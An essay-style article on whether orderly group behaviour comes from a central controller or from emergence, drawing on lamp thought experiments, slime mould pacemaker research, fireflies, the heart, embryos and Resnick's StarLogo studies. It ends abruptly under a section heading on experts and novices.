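# Attributing Emergent Collective Behaviour to a Central Controller

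## What it means for a group to have a controller

Attributing collective behaviour to a central controller means explaining a group's orderly behaviour by one individual, or one outside party, that directs it. For example, an onlooker may see a flock of birds turn together and credit the bird at the front. The question of whether someone is in charge also arises for ants on a trail, traders in a market and computer programs that exchange messages. Sometimes a controller does direct the group, but the order can also come from members responding to whatever is near them. Fairly often, a few members have more influence than the rest although nobody is in command.

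The literature uses "leader", "control" and "coordination" in several senses, so this section begins with definitions. A *collective pattern* is an order visible in the group as a whole, such as a flock's turn or a word that a community comes to use. *Emergence* occurs when interactions among members produce such a pattern without any member having a plan of it. Resnick (1994) uses the immune system as an example in *Learning About Life*, an essay on teaching children about living systems, and describes antibodies that attack bacteria systematically as "coordinated without a coordinator". Economists and political theorists have an older name, spontaneous order, for much the same thing. In *Spontaneous Order*, Sternberg (2025) says it exists when a pattern that no coordinator arranged emerges from the interactions of many dispersed elements, and she gives language, law and money as examples.

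A *controller* is a member of the group, or an outsider, that directs the others while the pattern forms, and without which the pattern would not form. A bird that calls loudly throughout a turn is not a controller if the flock would have turned anyway. Air is not a controller either, because it does not direct the birds, even though no flock could turn without it. A controller need not govern everything the others do. A sheepdog controls a flock without determining where each sheep puts its feet. Resnick quotes the computer scientist Christopher Langton, for whom life emerges "with no global controller responsible for the behavior of every part", but hardly anything would qualify as a controller by that standard.

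The remaining terms describe roles that are easy to confuse with control. A *leader* is a member with more influence on the group than others have, but need not be a controller. A *coordinator* assigns or schedules the work of others, whether appointed or self-appointed. (Sternberg uses "coordinator" more broadly to include anyone who arranges the pattern.) A *designer* set the members' rules, training or environment beforehand but does not direct them during the event. A *common cause* acts on many members at once and makes them behave alike without their influencing one another, as when sudden heavy rain makes everyone leave a square.

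A *centralised explanation* traces a pattern to a controller, and a *decentralised explanation* traces it to local interactions. An explanation based on a designer or a common cause is neither, so refuting a centralised explanation does not establish the decentralised one.

### Four rows of lamps

An observer watches a row of ten lamps flash together once a second. A power cable and a signal wire run the length of the row, behind a panel that the observer cannot open. Four mechanisms could produce this flashing.

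The clock row has a controller. Lamp 1 contains a master clock that sends a pulse down the signal wire every second, and each lamp flashes when the pulse arrives. The other nine lamps have no timers.

In the adjustment row, every lamp has its own cheap timer and sends a pulse down the signal wire whenever it flashes. Each lamp responds only to the two nearest lamps on either side. If their pulses come slightly before its own flash, it brings its next flash forward a little; if they come after, it holds its next flash back. Someone switches the lamps on at slightly different moments, and after a while they all flash in step. No lamp contains a schedule for the row, so the unison is emergent.

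In the mains row, the lamps have no timers and the signal wire is idle. A pump elsewhere on the circuit is a common cause of the flashes. It makes the supply voltage jump once a second, and each lamp flashes when it jumps.

In the preset row, the maker set each lamp's accurate timer to the same second at the factory. The signal wire is idle and the supply is steady. This row had a designer, but it now runs by itself.

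From in front of the panel, the four rows look the same. An observer could film them all evening and learn nothing about the mechanism, because the footage would show only simultaneous flashes. Biologists have met this problem in the field. *Anatomy of Leadership in Collective Behaviour* (Garland, Berdahl and colleagues, 2018) points out that a lead animal may signal departure with a call, a gesture or a movement too slight for a GPS collar to pick up. If the group then moves in unison, the tracks don't show which animal led. If the least dominant animals respond first, the tracks wrongly suggest that they led.

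So the observer has to interfere. If the signal wire continues past an empty socket and only the lamps in the mains row react to a jump in voltage, the wiring implies the following results.

| Row | Remove lamp 1 | Remove lamp 6 | Cut the signal wire between lamps 4 and 5 | Add a voltage jump between two flashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | All go dark | The rest continue in step | Lamps 5 to 10 go dark | No change |
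| Adjustment | The rest continue in step | The rest continue in step | Both parts keep flashing but drift apart | No change |
| Mains | The rest continue in step | The rest continue in step | No change | All flash out of turn together |
| Preset | The rest continue in step | The rest continue in step | No change | No change |

Removing lamp 6 is not a useful test, because the other nine lamps carry on in every row. Removing a lamp is informative only if that lamp is the suspected controller. If the clock had been in a cupboard down the corridor, removing lamps would not have revealed it. Cutting the wire is more informative, but the observer has to wait for the result. If the two parts of the adjustment row settle on rates that differ by one part in a thousand, they take a little over eight minutes to drift half a second apart. An observer who left after a minute would report that cutting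 the wire had no effect.

The preset row poses another problem because every test on it comes out negative, and a row directed by a hidden radio transmitter would give the same results. To identify preset timers, the observer needs a test that gives a positive result. The observer can get one by delaying lamp 6, along with its timer, by a fifth of a second. In the clock row and the mains row, the lamp is back in step at the next flash. In the adjustment row, it gradually returns to step over a number of flashes and pulls its neighbours slightly out of time as it does so. In the preset row, it stays a fifth of a second late because nothing corrects it.

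The clock is a controller and the pump is only a common cause, even though wiring diagrams of the clock row and the mains row would have the same shape, with a single source acting on all the lamps. The difference is that the clock's pulses are there to time the lamps, whereas the pump would jolt the voltage in the same way if nobody had installed any lamps. Drawing this distinction requires a judgement about what the source is for, which is easy with clocks and pumps but much harder when the source is a news report that sends every trader to the same side of the market.

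### Degrees of control, and its timescale

Unlike the lamps, most real groups have mixed mechanisms. Garland and colleagues define leadership broadly, as an individual's "asymmetric potential to impact the trajectory of agents in the group", and place groups on a continuum from centralised to distributed. They also distinguish the sources of this asymmetry. Some animals lead because of rank or age. Others lead because they know something, as when one animal spots a predator and bolts and the rest follow, even though it only wanted to get away. Still others have influence because of their position. If animals attend more to those ahead of them than to those behind, the ones in front steer the group without any special knowledge, status or wish to lead.

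The "target-driven" leader comes closest to a controller in this scheme. It deliberately steers the group to a goal that the group would not reach without it. Garland and colleagues give the example of a sheepdog that barks, stares and shifts its posture until the flock reaches the barn. They also state the idea as a formula with two conditions: the individual has some net influence on the group, and the group approaches the target over time. The formula is weaker than the verbal definition because it omits the requirement that the group would fail without the leader. A sheep with a little influence, in a flock that was already heading for the barn, would satisfy both conditions. The omitted requirement is the one that distinguishes a controller from a leader.

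For a middling case, suppose that lamp 1 in the adjustment row ignores all the others while they go on responding to it. The row will settle on lamp 1's rhythm, so lamp 1 is a strong leader. If lamp 1 is removed, the other nine stay in step at a slightly different tempo. Whether lamp 1 was a controller depends on how one describes the pattern. It was not if the pattern is the unison, which survives without it, but it was if the pattern is unison at exactly that tempo. Two people who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about control because they describe the pattern differently.

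The answer also depends on the period considered. Garland and colleagues' running example is a herd of migrating caribou. Older and more experienced animals are thought to guide the migration as a whole, while pregnant or nursing females may steer the herd to better grazing along the way. A male in rut strongly influences the females he drives about, but hardly affects the migration. A calf follows its mother, but the male ignores her. Who leads the herd therefore depends on the period and on which followers are considered. An animal that leads for a few minutes near a food source it knows may not show up as a leader in an average over the whole season.

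In the preset row, whether someone is a designer or a controller depends on the timescale. Timers drift, and two that differ by one part in a million are half a second apart after about six days. Suppose a technician resets them every night. During a single evening the row has no controller, because the technician set the timers beforehand and left, and so is only a designer. Over a year, the technician meets the definition of a controller, because they act on the lamps repeatedly while the pattern persists, and it would break down without their visits.

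A group can have a designer who never planned the pattern. Resnick describes a small LEGO robot that he and his colleagues programmed to follow a line on the floor, with one rule for veering right and another for veering left. They had written no rule for the end of the line and did not know what the robot would do there. It turned round and followed the line back. Knowing that a system has a designer therefore does not show whether the designer intended the behaviour, as the lamp maker intended the unison, or only chose the rules that produced it, as Resnick's team did.

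### Invisible hands and hidden hands

Philosophers have terms for two ways in which appearances can mislead about design. Nozick (1994), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, restates a distinction he first drew in 1974, when he described how a state could arise from private protection agencies without anyone intending to found one. An *invisible-hand explanation*, a name he took from Adam Smith, shows how a pattern that looks consciously designed arose from the interactions of agents who had no such pattern in mind. A *hidden-hand explanation* shows that events that look accidental or unrelated result from somebody's intentional design.

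Nozick describes two kinds of invisible-hand process. In an equilibrium process, each part adjusts to local conditions, which changes the conditions of nearby parts, until the adjustments produce a pattern. The adjustment row is an equilibrium process. In a filtering process, something eliminates whatever does not fit. For example, if a fault burned out every lamp that flashed out of turn, the surviving lamps would flash together even though none had adjusted to another.

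Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation is the standard example of an equilibrium process. *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren, 1987) describes the version that the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used in her 1978 analysis. Seventy people, 35 white and 35 black, live one to a house along a line, in random order. Each wants only that their own colour not be in the minority in their neighbourhood, meaning their own house and the four on either side. Anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest place that meets this condition. After two rounds of moving, everyone is satisfied and the line has sorted into six segregated clusters. Someone who saw only the clusters might suspect that a housing authority's policy had produced them, and in some real towns that would be correct. The model shows that clusters can also form without a policy, so finding out whether a particular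 town had one requires checking its records.

Ullmann-Margalit called explanations of this kind "aggregate" and distinguished them from "functional-evolutionary" ones, in which a custom persists because it helps its society survive. The Hopi rain ceremonies, for example, may last because they regularly bring a scattered people together. An aggregate account explains how a pattern arose, while a functional-evolutionary one explains why it persists. Curren doubts that the evolutionary kind is separate. Still, the difference between origin and persistence matters to anyone looking for a controller, since a pattern may begin without one and acquire one later. Ullmann-Margalit (1997) argues in *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason* that the conservative use of the invisible hand against liberals and social planners depends on confusing the two kinds of explanation.

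Accounts of invisible-hand explanations differ on how much the members may foresee and intend. Ullmann-Margalit's 1978 account requires that they neither foresee the pattern nor intend it. Curren finds this too strict, because traders may foresee that the price of beets will reach a certain level, and may even try to push it there, but lack the power to move it. He proposes that an invisible-hand explanation requires only that no individual or collective combines power, effort and foresight. Tieffenbach's *Invisible-hand explanations* (2013) loosens the condition further. Members may act in order to bring the outcome about, provided that they see it as the sum of their separate actions and not as something they do jointly. She borrows a case from the philosopher John Searle, in which businessmen have learnt at business school that they help humanity best by pursuing their own profit, and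 each sets out to help humanity in that way. They know they share this goal, but they do not act together.

Curren's test seems the most useful of these for finding a controller, because it requires a controller to have power as well as knowledge. Evidence that a member predicted or wanted the pattern is not enough to show that the member produced it.

Some cases belong partly under both headings. Nozick imagines a government that gives poor families vouchers for hours of help. Whoever provides the help receives the voucher and can spend it on help from someone else. If the designers arrange the incentives to produce a certain pattern, they can see the pattern but the people inside cannot. Nozick also sketches how a ruling class could form without anyone aiming at one. Wealthy parents send their children to the same schools and holiday places, the children marry one another, the families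 hire from their own circle, and eventually they set up organisations to deal with officials. Once the class exists, its members may maintain it deliberately. Unlike the preset lamps, which had a designer but no controller afterwards, the ruling class starts without a designer and may later exercise control.

An observer can therefore make two errors. The first is to see a controller where there is none, as when someone looks at the adjustment row and searches for a master clock. Resnick calls the habit behind this error the centralised mindset. The second is to miss a controller who is present. Suppose one person controls ten lamps in ten different houses by radio, flashing them to spell out a message. The flashes seem random to the neighbours, who think the lamps are faulty. Hidden-hand explanations have a poor reputation because, as Nozick remarks, they tend toward theories of ruling classes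 and conspiracies, but such an explanation would be correct here.

It is often sound to assume that someone arranged a pattern. Resnick gives the neat rows of corn that a farmer planted and the ballet that a choreographer planned as reasons why people come to expect central control. Strictly, both are cases of design, since the farmer does not direct the corn as it grows and the choreographer may be absent from the performance. Each of the two errors can therefore concern the designer as easily as the controller, and an observer can be right about one and wrong about the other. Someone who says that nobody is directing the preset lamps is right, but would be wrong to add that nobody arranged their pattern.

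## Cases in which scientists assumed a leader

Scientists have sometimes credited a group with a controller it did not have. A well-known case is the cellular slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, which lives as separate amoebae that feed on bacteria. When the food runs out, the amoebae spread out evenly. Some hours later they gather in thousands around separate centres. Each group becomes a slug that crawls for a while and then turns into a stalk carrying spores. The amoebae find the centres by moving towards a chemical they release themselves, which in this species is cyclic AMP (cAMP).

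For many years, according to Resnick, biologists trying to explain where the centres come from believed that a few specialised "founder" or "pacemaker" cells sent out a signal and the rest came to it. Such a cell would be a controller. Observations in a dish gave this belief some support. *How Animals Communicate*, a reference work of the 1970s, describes waves of cAMP that travel outward from the centres at regular intervals while the cells move inward. Each cell relays the signal to the next, which explains how it travels so far, but a relay still seems to need something to start it.

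### Clusters from identical cells

Keller and Segel (1970), in *Initiation of Slime Mold Aggregation Viewed as an Instability*, assumed all the cells were alike and asked whether an even layer of them would stay even. They had in mind a layer of fluid heated from below, which forms a regular pattern of currents once the heating is strong enough, although no part of the fluid differs from any other.

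In the simplest version of their model, cells have a density of *a* per unit area. They wander at random, so they diffuse at rate *D*, and they drift up any gradient of the chemical with strength χ. Each cell makes the chemical at rate *f*, and the chemical decays at rate *k*. When the cells are spread evenly, the chemical settles at *fa/k*, where production equals decay.

Suppose a broad region happens to have a few extra cells, which make extra chemical. If the region is so broad that little of the chemical leaks away, and the cell density changes slowly enough for the chemical level to adjust, then each extra cell per unit area raises the local level by *f/k*. The chemical level therefore rises in the same direction as the cell density, with a gradient *f/k* times as steep.

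Two flows of cells follow from this. If *s* is the slope of the cell density, random wandering carries cells down it at a rate of *D·s*. The pull of the chemical carries cells up it at a rate of χ·*a*·(*f/k*)·*s*, because the chemical's gradient is (*f/k*)·*s* and there are *a* cells per unit area responding to it. The crowded region gains cells if the upward flow is the larger. The slope *s* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

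χ · *a* · *f* > *D* · *k*

When this condition holds, the even layer is unstable and any slight crowding grows. The size of the original crowding makes no difference, because *s* has cancelled, and the cells there need not be unusual in any way.

For example, let *D* = 2, *k* = 3, *a* = 10 and *f* = 0.5 in arbitrary units, so that *D·k* is 6. If χ is 1, the left side is 5 and the layer is stable. On a slope of 1, wandering carries 2 cells down for every 1.67 that the chemical draws up, so the crowding fades. If χ rises to 1.5 for every cell, the left side is 7.5. Wandering still carries 2 cells down, but the chemical now draws 2.5 up, so the crowding grows into a cluster.

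Narrower patches of crowding grow less readily, because the chemical diffuses out of them. For a ripple of wavelength λ, the right side of the condition becomes *D*·(*k* + *D*<sub>c</sub>·(2π/λ)²), where *D*<sub>c</sub> is the rate at which the chemical diffuses. If *D*<sub>c</sub> is 1 in the unstable example, only ripples longer than about 7.3 units grow. Under this formula, the widest ripples always become unstable first, so the model predicts infinitely distant clusters at the onset of aggregation. Keller and Segel called this physically unrealistic and expected a fuller model to correct it.

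They also allowed for cells that release more of the chemical when they sense more of it. If a small rise in the level makes the cells add more than the extra decay removes, the level keeps rising on its own and the cells then follow it. This resembles the relay more closely than the steady production in the worked example does.

In the model, something has to push the cells over the threshold, and there was evidence of such a change. The biologist John Bonner's group had just found that the cells' sensitivity to the chemical and their output of it both rise about a hundredfold around the time aggregation begins. The non-aggregating mutants they examined showed no such rise. This fits the model, but it would also fit a pacemaker, whose signal would carry further as the other cells grew more sensitive.

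A prediction about small drops of water may provide a stronger test. A drop has no room for wide ripples, so the model implies that cells at a given density will begin to aggregate later in a smaller drop. Konijn had already reported such delays. If aggregation depended on rare pacemakers, many small drops would probably contain none and never aggregate, while the drops that did contain one would aggregate on time. An average delay across many drops would not distinguish the two explanations, so the test requires results for individual drops.

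Keller and Segel listed several things that their analysis did not require to explain how aggregation starts, including special cells at the centres and impulses paced from there, but added that these might still play an important part. They discussed the related idea that centres release a substance to keep other centres at a distance, but wrote that "doubt remains as to whether the amoebae realize this". The model shows that identical cells can form clusters, but observation is needed to determine whether these cells do it that way.

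### The dispute over pacemakers

Evelyn Fox Keller, who later became a historian and philosopher of science, described how the model was received in a 1983 article and in her book *Reflections on Gender and Science* (1985). By her account, researchers kept assuming for another decade that aggregation required pacemakers, with an enthusiasm that suggested "this question was in some sense foreclosed". She thought that scientists find a single central governor a simpler and more natural explanation than interaction among equals, and therefore risk "imposing on nature the very stories we like to hear". Resnick quotes this remark to support his own claim about a centralised mindset.

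Keller was describing the reception of her own model, and she may have attributed to prejudice what others would attribute to the evidence. Her colleagues did have reasons to hesitate. Regular pulsing is the most striking feature of aggregating slime mould, and the simplified model of 1970 did not pulse. Keller and Segel suggested that a fuller version might, but said that this needed further analysis. A pacemaker explained the pulses directly. Researchers can have good reasons and still prefer explanations with a leader, so this does not refute Keller, but the delay in accepting her model is by itself weak evidence of such a preference.

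It is also hard to say when the dispute ended. Resnick dates the acceptance of aggregation without pacemakers to the early 1980s, after further work by Cohen and Hagan in 1981. Yet *Pacemakers in aggregation fields of Dictyostelium discoideum* (1988) still examines whether a single cell can pace a whole field. In its model, this depends on whether the cell's stimulation of itself outweighs the loss of cAMP by diffusion and breakdown.

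### What the amoebae do

Researchers can now watch the signalling in living cells by using fluorescent proteins that respond to cAMP. In *The Onset of Collective Behavior in Social Amoebae*, Gregor, Fujimoto and colleagues (2010) found that the pulses come from a fixed place even though cells constantly move into and out of it. This movement is close to a natural removal test, because if one cell were the pacemaker, the source should move with it or stop when it left. They also found that isolated cells begin to pulse regularly when the surrounding cAMP is high enough, so the capacity to pulse is not confined to cells at a centre. Below that level, single cells pulse at random, which is critical to getting the group started.

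Ford, Manhart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling periodic long-range signalling to drive a morphogenetic transition*, followed individual cells from starvation to aggregation. Before the waves appeared, each cell pulsed about once every 12 minutes on average. Once about 4 minutes had passed since a cell's last pulse, its chance of pulsing again did not depend on how long it had waited. The pulses occurred in scattered places and mostly died out without starting a wave. The researchers concluded that this pattern was inconsistent with individual pacemaker cells organising the waves, although a chance cluster of cells might act collectively as a pacemaker.

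About five or six hours into starvation, some of the waves broke and their loose ends curled into rotating spirals, which neither side of the old dispute had expected. The end of such a wave keeps circling, and each turn sends another wave outward. Spirals produce waves faster and more regularly than the scattered early sources, so they gradually replace them across the dish. The centre of a spiral organises the cells' movement, but the signal circulates around it and no cell there has to time the waves.

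In a further experiment, Ford and colleagues engineered cells to make cAMP under blue light, then pulsed the light on a small patch of them. Other cells gathered at the patch when the pulses came roughly every 3.5 to 4.5 minutes. With faster pulses, the cells could not relay every one, and other sources took over. When the experimenters gradually shortened the interval from 5 minutes to 3.5, the patch drew in cells from neighbouring territories and formed unusually large clusters. In those dishes, the experimenters acted as a controller through the patch. The cells in the patch were of the same engineered kind as those around them, so a cell need not belong to a special type to occupy the centre.

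Some researchers still think special cells matter at the very beginning. For *Exploring rare cellular activity in more than one million cells* (2021), Ichimura, Kakizuka and colleagues filmed about 240,000 slime mould cells from a single clone, taking a picture every 30 seconds. For the first hour and a half, most pictures showed fewer than ten cells pulsing. Soon afterwards, a pulse in one cell spread to several neighbours. Horikawa and Takemoto (2024) go further in *Analysis of the singularity cells controlling the pattern formation in multi-cellular systems*, a commentary on their own project. They report that 0.2 per cent of cells are "leaders" that start the waves and 10 per cent are "followers" that amplify them. In their simulations, spirals do not form without the patchiness these cells create.

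These results are hard to reconcile with those of Ford and colleagues. If each of 240,000 cells pulsed once in 12 minutes, about 10,000 of them would start a pulse in any half-minute, whereas Ichimura and colleagues saw fewer than ten. A thousandfold gap is large, even though the groups used different cell lines and microscopes and may not count the same events as pulses. The figure of 0.2 per cent would represent only about eight leaders if it comes from the 4,000 cells that Horikawa and Takemoto describe analysing in detail.

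Even if the counts agreed, starting a wave would not make a cell a controller. The cell would be one only if the wave would not have formed without it, and a film cannot show this, because another cell might have fired a minute later. *Predicting the Distribution of Spiral Waves from Cell Properties* describes a model with no built-in pacemakers. Its cells mature at different times, and those that happen to be pulsing when signalling becomes possible start the first waves. Cells also vary in the model in *Spontaneous center formation in Dictyostelium discoideum* (Vidal-Henriquez and Gholami, 2019), and stable centres appear by themselves where the cells are most crowded. In both models, some cells become pacemakers through their timing or position. Silencing the earliest cells would test whether others can take the role. If they can, the waves should begin elsewhere with little delay.

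The cells' movement also provides statistical evidence. In *A critical-like collective state leads to long-range cell communication*, De Palo, Yi and Endres (2017) point out that cells moving in the same direction could be following a leader or organising themselves. Each cell's small departures from the common movement are more informative, because cells that only followed a leader would depart from its course independently, whereas cells that influence their neighbours would share their departures over long distances. De Palo and colleagues report evidence of self-organisation at the onset of aggregation.

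The evidence has gone against the original pacemaker theory, in which a specialised cell signals the others to gather. It also counts against part of the simplified Keller–Segel model. In the dishes that Ford and colleagues filmed, the cells were already exchanging waves of signals while they were still spread evenly, so the signals became organised before the cells crowded together. Keller and Segel were right that aggregation does not require a special cell, but the mechanism they worked out in most detail is probably not the one the amoebae use.

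### Flocks and fireflies

The English naturalist Edmund Selous, who spent decades watching birds, made a different mistake about flocks. He saw them rise and turn apparently in a single instant, and he looked for a leader or signal that would account for it but found none. In *Thought-Transference (or What?) in Birds* (1931), he concluded that a thought must pass through all the birds together. People sometimes wrongly list him among those who could not do without a leader. He accepted thought transference because he did not know of another explanation, that each bird might be responding to its neighbours too quickly for the eye to catch the delay.

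In the 1970s the American biologist Frank Heppner and a colleague proposed that birds in a flock might coordinate by electromagnetic signals. In 1990 he and the mathematician Ulf Grenander published a computer model in which the birds keep a suitable distance from their neighbours, hold a preferred speed and meet random disturbances such as gusts. No bird has a special role, and the result looks like a flock. The model also attracts every bird to a roost, which is a common cause in the sense used here, so local interaction does not produce all of its order. Like the slime mould model, it showed that an exotic explanation was unnecessary, but it did not measure what real birds respond to.

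Fireflies are closer to the slime mould case. In parts of South-East Asia, large numbers of males gather in trees and flash in unison, and travellers' reports of this puzzled Western naturalists in the early twentieth century. In a letter to *Science* in 1917, Philip Laurent attributed the effect to the twitching of his own eyelids. A year later, George Hudson argued in the same journal that people cannot keep perfect time without a leader whom they have trained to follow, and he doubted that insects could do better. Others supposed that one firefly set the beat. Half a century later, John and Elisabeth Buck released captured fireflies in a darkened room in Thailand. The insects flashed out of step at first, then synchronised in twos and threes, and these groups grew, whereas a leader would have brought them all into step at once. Later experiments showed that a firefly shifts its own rhythm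 in response to an artificial flash, much as each lamp in the adjustment row does, and mathematicians have since worked out when such adjustments lead to unison.

Hudson's error can look reasonable because he generalised from orchestras and choirs, which have conductors. He wrongly assumed that any group needs a leader to keep time.

### The heart and the embryo

Biologists have also looked for a central controller and found one, as in the heart. Heart muscle cells contract in a coordinated wave, and many can beat alone, so they might well have coordinated without a leader, as fireflies do. In 1907 Arthur Keith and Martin Flack described the sinoatrial node, a small knot of tissue where the great veins enter the right side of the heart. Later recordings showed that the electrical wave of each beat starts there. Warming the node speeds up the whole heart and cooling it slows the heart, while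 warming other parts of a healthy heart has no such effect.

The node sets the heart's normal tempo, but if it fails, the heart usually goes on beating, because tissue further along takes over at a slower rate. The node is like the lamp that does not respond to its neighbours while they follow it. It consists of thousands of cells that keep one another in step through electrical contacts, and no single cell sets the time. The heartbeat is therefore under central control at the scale of the organ, but not within the node. This can also change with the state of the heart. In cardiac fibrillation, which Ford and colleagues mention as a relative of the slime mould's spirals, circulating waves drive the muscle independently of the pacemaker.

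The evidence for a leader is stronger in embryos. In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold published experiments in which they took a small piece of tissue from a newt embryo, at the upper lip of the opening where cells move inside, and grafted it onto the opposite side of another embryo. A second body axis formed there, in some cases with a recognisable spinal cord and rows of muscle. Donor and host came from species with different pigmentation, so the experimenters could see that much of the second body consisted of host cells, which the graft had redirected from becoming belly. Spemann called the grafted tissue the organiser. He had already found, by tying off newt eggs with a loop of hair, that a half without this region develops into a shapeless piece of belly tissue.

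The organiser therefore passes tests of both removal and addition, which no candidate pacemaker cell in the slime mould has done. But its control is looser than its name suggests. In the 1930s embryologists found that dead organiser tissue and many unrelated substances could also prompt host cells to form nerve tissue. Much of the information about what to build was evidently in the responding cells, and the organiser's signals determined where they used it.

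### Counting the errors

These cases show that able scientists have inferred a leader where there was none, and have sometimes kept to that inference after someone described an alternative, but they don't show how often this happens. Keller and Resnick chose the slime mould because it illustrated their point, and a writer arguing the opposite could cite many cases in which a central controller does exist, such as hearts, embryos and flocks herded by sheepdogs.

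Anecdotes about scientists who wrongly assumed a leader do not show how common the mistake was. If biologists had suspected a leader in 80 collective patterns and been right about 75 of them, the five errors would make as good a set of anecdotes as fifty would. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to list patterns without regard to how the research on each turned out, record which explanation researchers first favoured, and compare it with what later experiments found. The list would also have to include cases like Selous's, in which the observer correctly rejected a leader but still got the explanation wrong. Some entries could not be given a definite score. The slime mould would count as an error if the claim was that a specialised cell must summon the others, but if the claim was only that a few cells start the first waves, it is too early to call it wrong.

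## How people explain group behaviour in interviews and experiments

Psychologists can count errors more easily than historians can, because they choose the patterns that people see and already know what produced each one. Much of the research on how people explain group behaviour starts from Resnick's claim in *Beyond the Centralized Mindset* (1996) that people who see a pattern generally assume someone or something created it and directs it. He wrote that they think patterns arise "by lead or by seed". A lead is an individual who directs the pattern, such as the bird that people suppose guides a flock. A seed is an existing unevenness in the surroundings from which the pattern grows, as a pearl grows around a grain of sand.

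The claim that people look for either a leader or a seed needs different evidence for each part. A seed, such as a broken bridge that causes a traffic jam, directs nobody and so is not a controller. Wrongly blaming a bridge is therefore a different mistake from wrongly looking for a leader, and much of Resnick's evidence concerns seeds.

### What the StarLogo students did

About a dozen high-school students took part in Resnick's project. They typically came to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for eight to ten sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, and most worked in pairs. They used StarLogo, a programming language Resnick had designed for the purpose. The user writes rules for thousands of simple creatures and watches what the group does. The creatures all move at once and can sense whatever is close to them.

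Two of the students, whom Resnick calls Ari and Fadhil, were learning to drive and chose to model a one-lane road. Each car slowed down if another was close ahead and otherwise sped up until it reached the speed limit. They added a police radar trap, gave the cars radar detectors, and got the jam they expected behind the trap. When only a quarter of the cars had detectors, the traffic looked the same, as Fadhil had predicted, because the cars that braked forced the others to brake.

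Then they removed the trap. Fadhil and the other students Resnick asked expected the cars to spread out evenly, but jams formed anyway. One student, Frank, explained his surprise: "I didn't think there would be any problem, since there was nothing there." Fadhil suspected that the cars' different starting speeds caused the jams, so the pair made the speeds equal, but jams still formed. He then realised that the cars started at random positions. A car two spaces behind another has to brake, which makes the next one brake, and so on. When the students spaced the cars evenly, no jam appeared.

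The students were wrong about what the program would do, and they would have been wrong about real roads too. In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues had 22 people drive around a circular track with no obstacles, and a jam formed and travelled backwards through the cars. But no student said that a leader caused jams. They thought a jam needed a cause at a particular place. Fadhil's experiments showed that a jam did need some unevenness to start from, but ordinary variation in the gaps between cars was enough, and the students had expected something larger.

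The project on ant cemeteries gives better evidence of a search for leaders. Frank and a student called Ramesh had seen ants gather their dead into piles and wanted to program the same behaviour. Ramesh first suggested that each ant start a cemetery wherever it found its first dead ant. Frank preferred to mark one patch of ground with a chemical. Resnick pointed out that someone or something had to choose the patch and asked, "Who is going to make that decision?" Frank laughed and suggested God. Later he proposed that the leader of the ants might tell the others where to go.

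Resnick remarks that Frank assumed the ants had a leader without asking whether they did. But Resnick's own question had implied that somebody made the decision, so Frank may only have been giving the kind of answer it called for. Ramesh's first idea, that every ant starts its own cemetery, doesn't fit Resnick's thesis well either, because such a colony has no central control. Resnick can count it as centralised only by treating each ant as the leader of a colony of one.

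The two students also resisted the decentralised solution Resnick suggested, in which ants pick up bodies and drop them near other bodies. They worried, understandably, that one ant might dismantle the pile another was building. Resnick and a student called Callie had the same worry about a similar program, in which 1,000 termites moved 2,000 wood chips. Each termite picked up a chip when it bumped into one and put it down when it bumped into another. After 2,000 steps there were about 100 piles with an average of 15 chips, and after 20,000 steps there were 34 piles with an average of 44. The scheme works because termites drop chips only beside other chips. They cannot restart a pile once they happen to clear it completely, so the number of piles can fall but never rise.

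Few people would predict this, whatever they believed about leaders. Callie did not ask for central control even when she was having trouble with the program. When Resnick offered to tell the termites where to put the piles, she called the idea boring, because then "you're telling them what to do".

The students were also designing programs rather than explaining what ants do, and a marked cemetery is a good design. The same applies to an earlier project in which Resnick had children program several software agents that could exchange messages. The children invariably put one agent in charge, and one of them called it "the teacher". This shows how children like to organise things, but their choice was not a mistake.

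Resnick found further support in interviews that the psychologist David Leiser published in 1983. Nearly half of the Israeli children he interviewed, aged 8 to 15, thought the government set all prices and paid all salaries. Some of the younger ones thought it also organised strikes. The belief about strikes is hard to defend, but the beliefs about prices and salaries exaggerated something true, since the Israeli government of that period controlled the prices of many basic goods and employed a large share of the workforce.

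### Mistaking the group for a large individual

Some errors that look like a belief in leaders may come from confusing a group with its members. *Thinking in Levels* (Wilensky and Resnick, 1999) distinguishes several meanings of "level". A general is on a higher level than a private because the general gives orders. A year is on a higher level than a month because it contains months. A traffic jam is on a higher level than its cars because it arises from their interactions. The cars in the jam keep changing, and it can move backwards while every car in it moves forwards.

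Wilensky and Resnick asked students how they would program slime mould cells to gather into clusters. Most said immediately that they would put one cell in charge and have it give orders to the rest. This is the clearest evidence in the StarLogo work that people attribute group patterns to a leader, although this question too asked students to design a behaviour rather than explain one, and Wilensky and Resnick describe their case studies as informal.

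About two dozen people, including high-school students and MIT researchers, were asked about a StarLogo model of slime mould in which each creature sniffs in three directions and turns towards the strongest scent. They had to predict what would happen if each creature sniffed in five directions instead. Most people expected fewer and larger clusters, but the program produces more and smaller ones. A creature with a better sense of smell finds others sooner and strays from them less, so a few creatures are enough to form a stable cluster. More than three-quarters of the answers were wrong. If 24 people had chosen between the two outcomes by coin toss, 19 or more would have been wrong only about once in 300 tries, so they must have shared some mistaken line of reasoning.

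Many people said the creatures were trying to get together, so a better sense of smell would help them. In fact, the creatures only follow a scent, and nothing in their rules refers to clusters. These people credited individual creatures with a purpose that made sense only for the group, but they did not pick out any creature as the leader.

Adults readily see purposes in groups. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that people describe moving triangles and circles as though they were chasing or hiding from one another. Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres (1999) repeated the experiment with clusters of small shapes instead of single ones. In the condition that most encouraged such descriptions, people were as likely to see purposeful action in the moving groups as in the single objects. Someone who says that a flock wants to land is describing the flock as one agent, without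 saying that any bird controls it, and may only be using a convenient way of talking. Bloom and Veres's result is evidence that people see groups as agents, which is compatible with the centralised mindset but doesn't establish it.

*Complex Systems in Education* (Jacobson and Wilensky, 2006) reviews studies by David Penner in which students understood that a pattern and its parts were connected but thought that the pattern caused the parts' behaviour. It also describes interviews in which Sharona Levy and Wilensky asked sixth-graders about everyday events involving many individuals. The children often thought in terms of small groups, a level they introduced between the individual and the whole. Those who built these groups up from interactions between neighbours tended to understand the system better than those who divided the whole into parts. Children of 11 or 12 can evidently reason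 about a group without giving it a leader, at least when the event is familiar.

### Experts, novices and the effect of teaching

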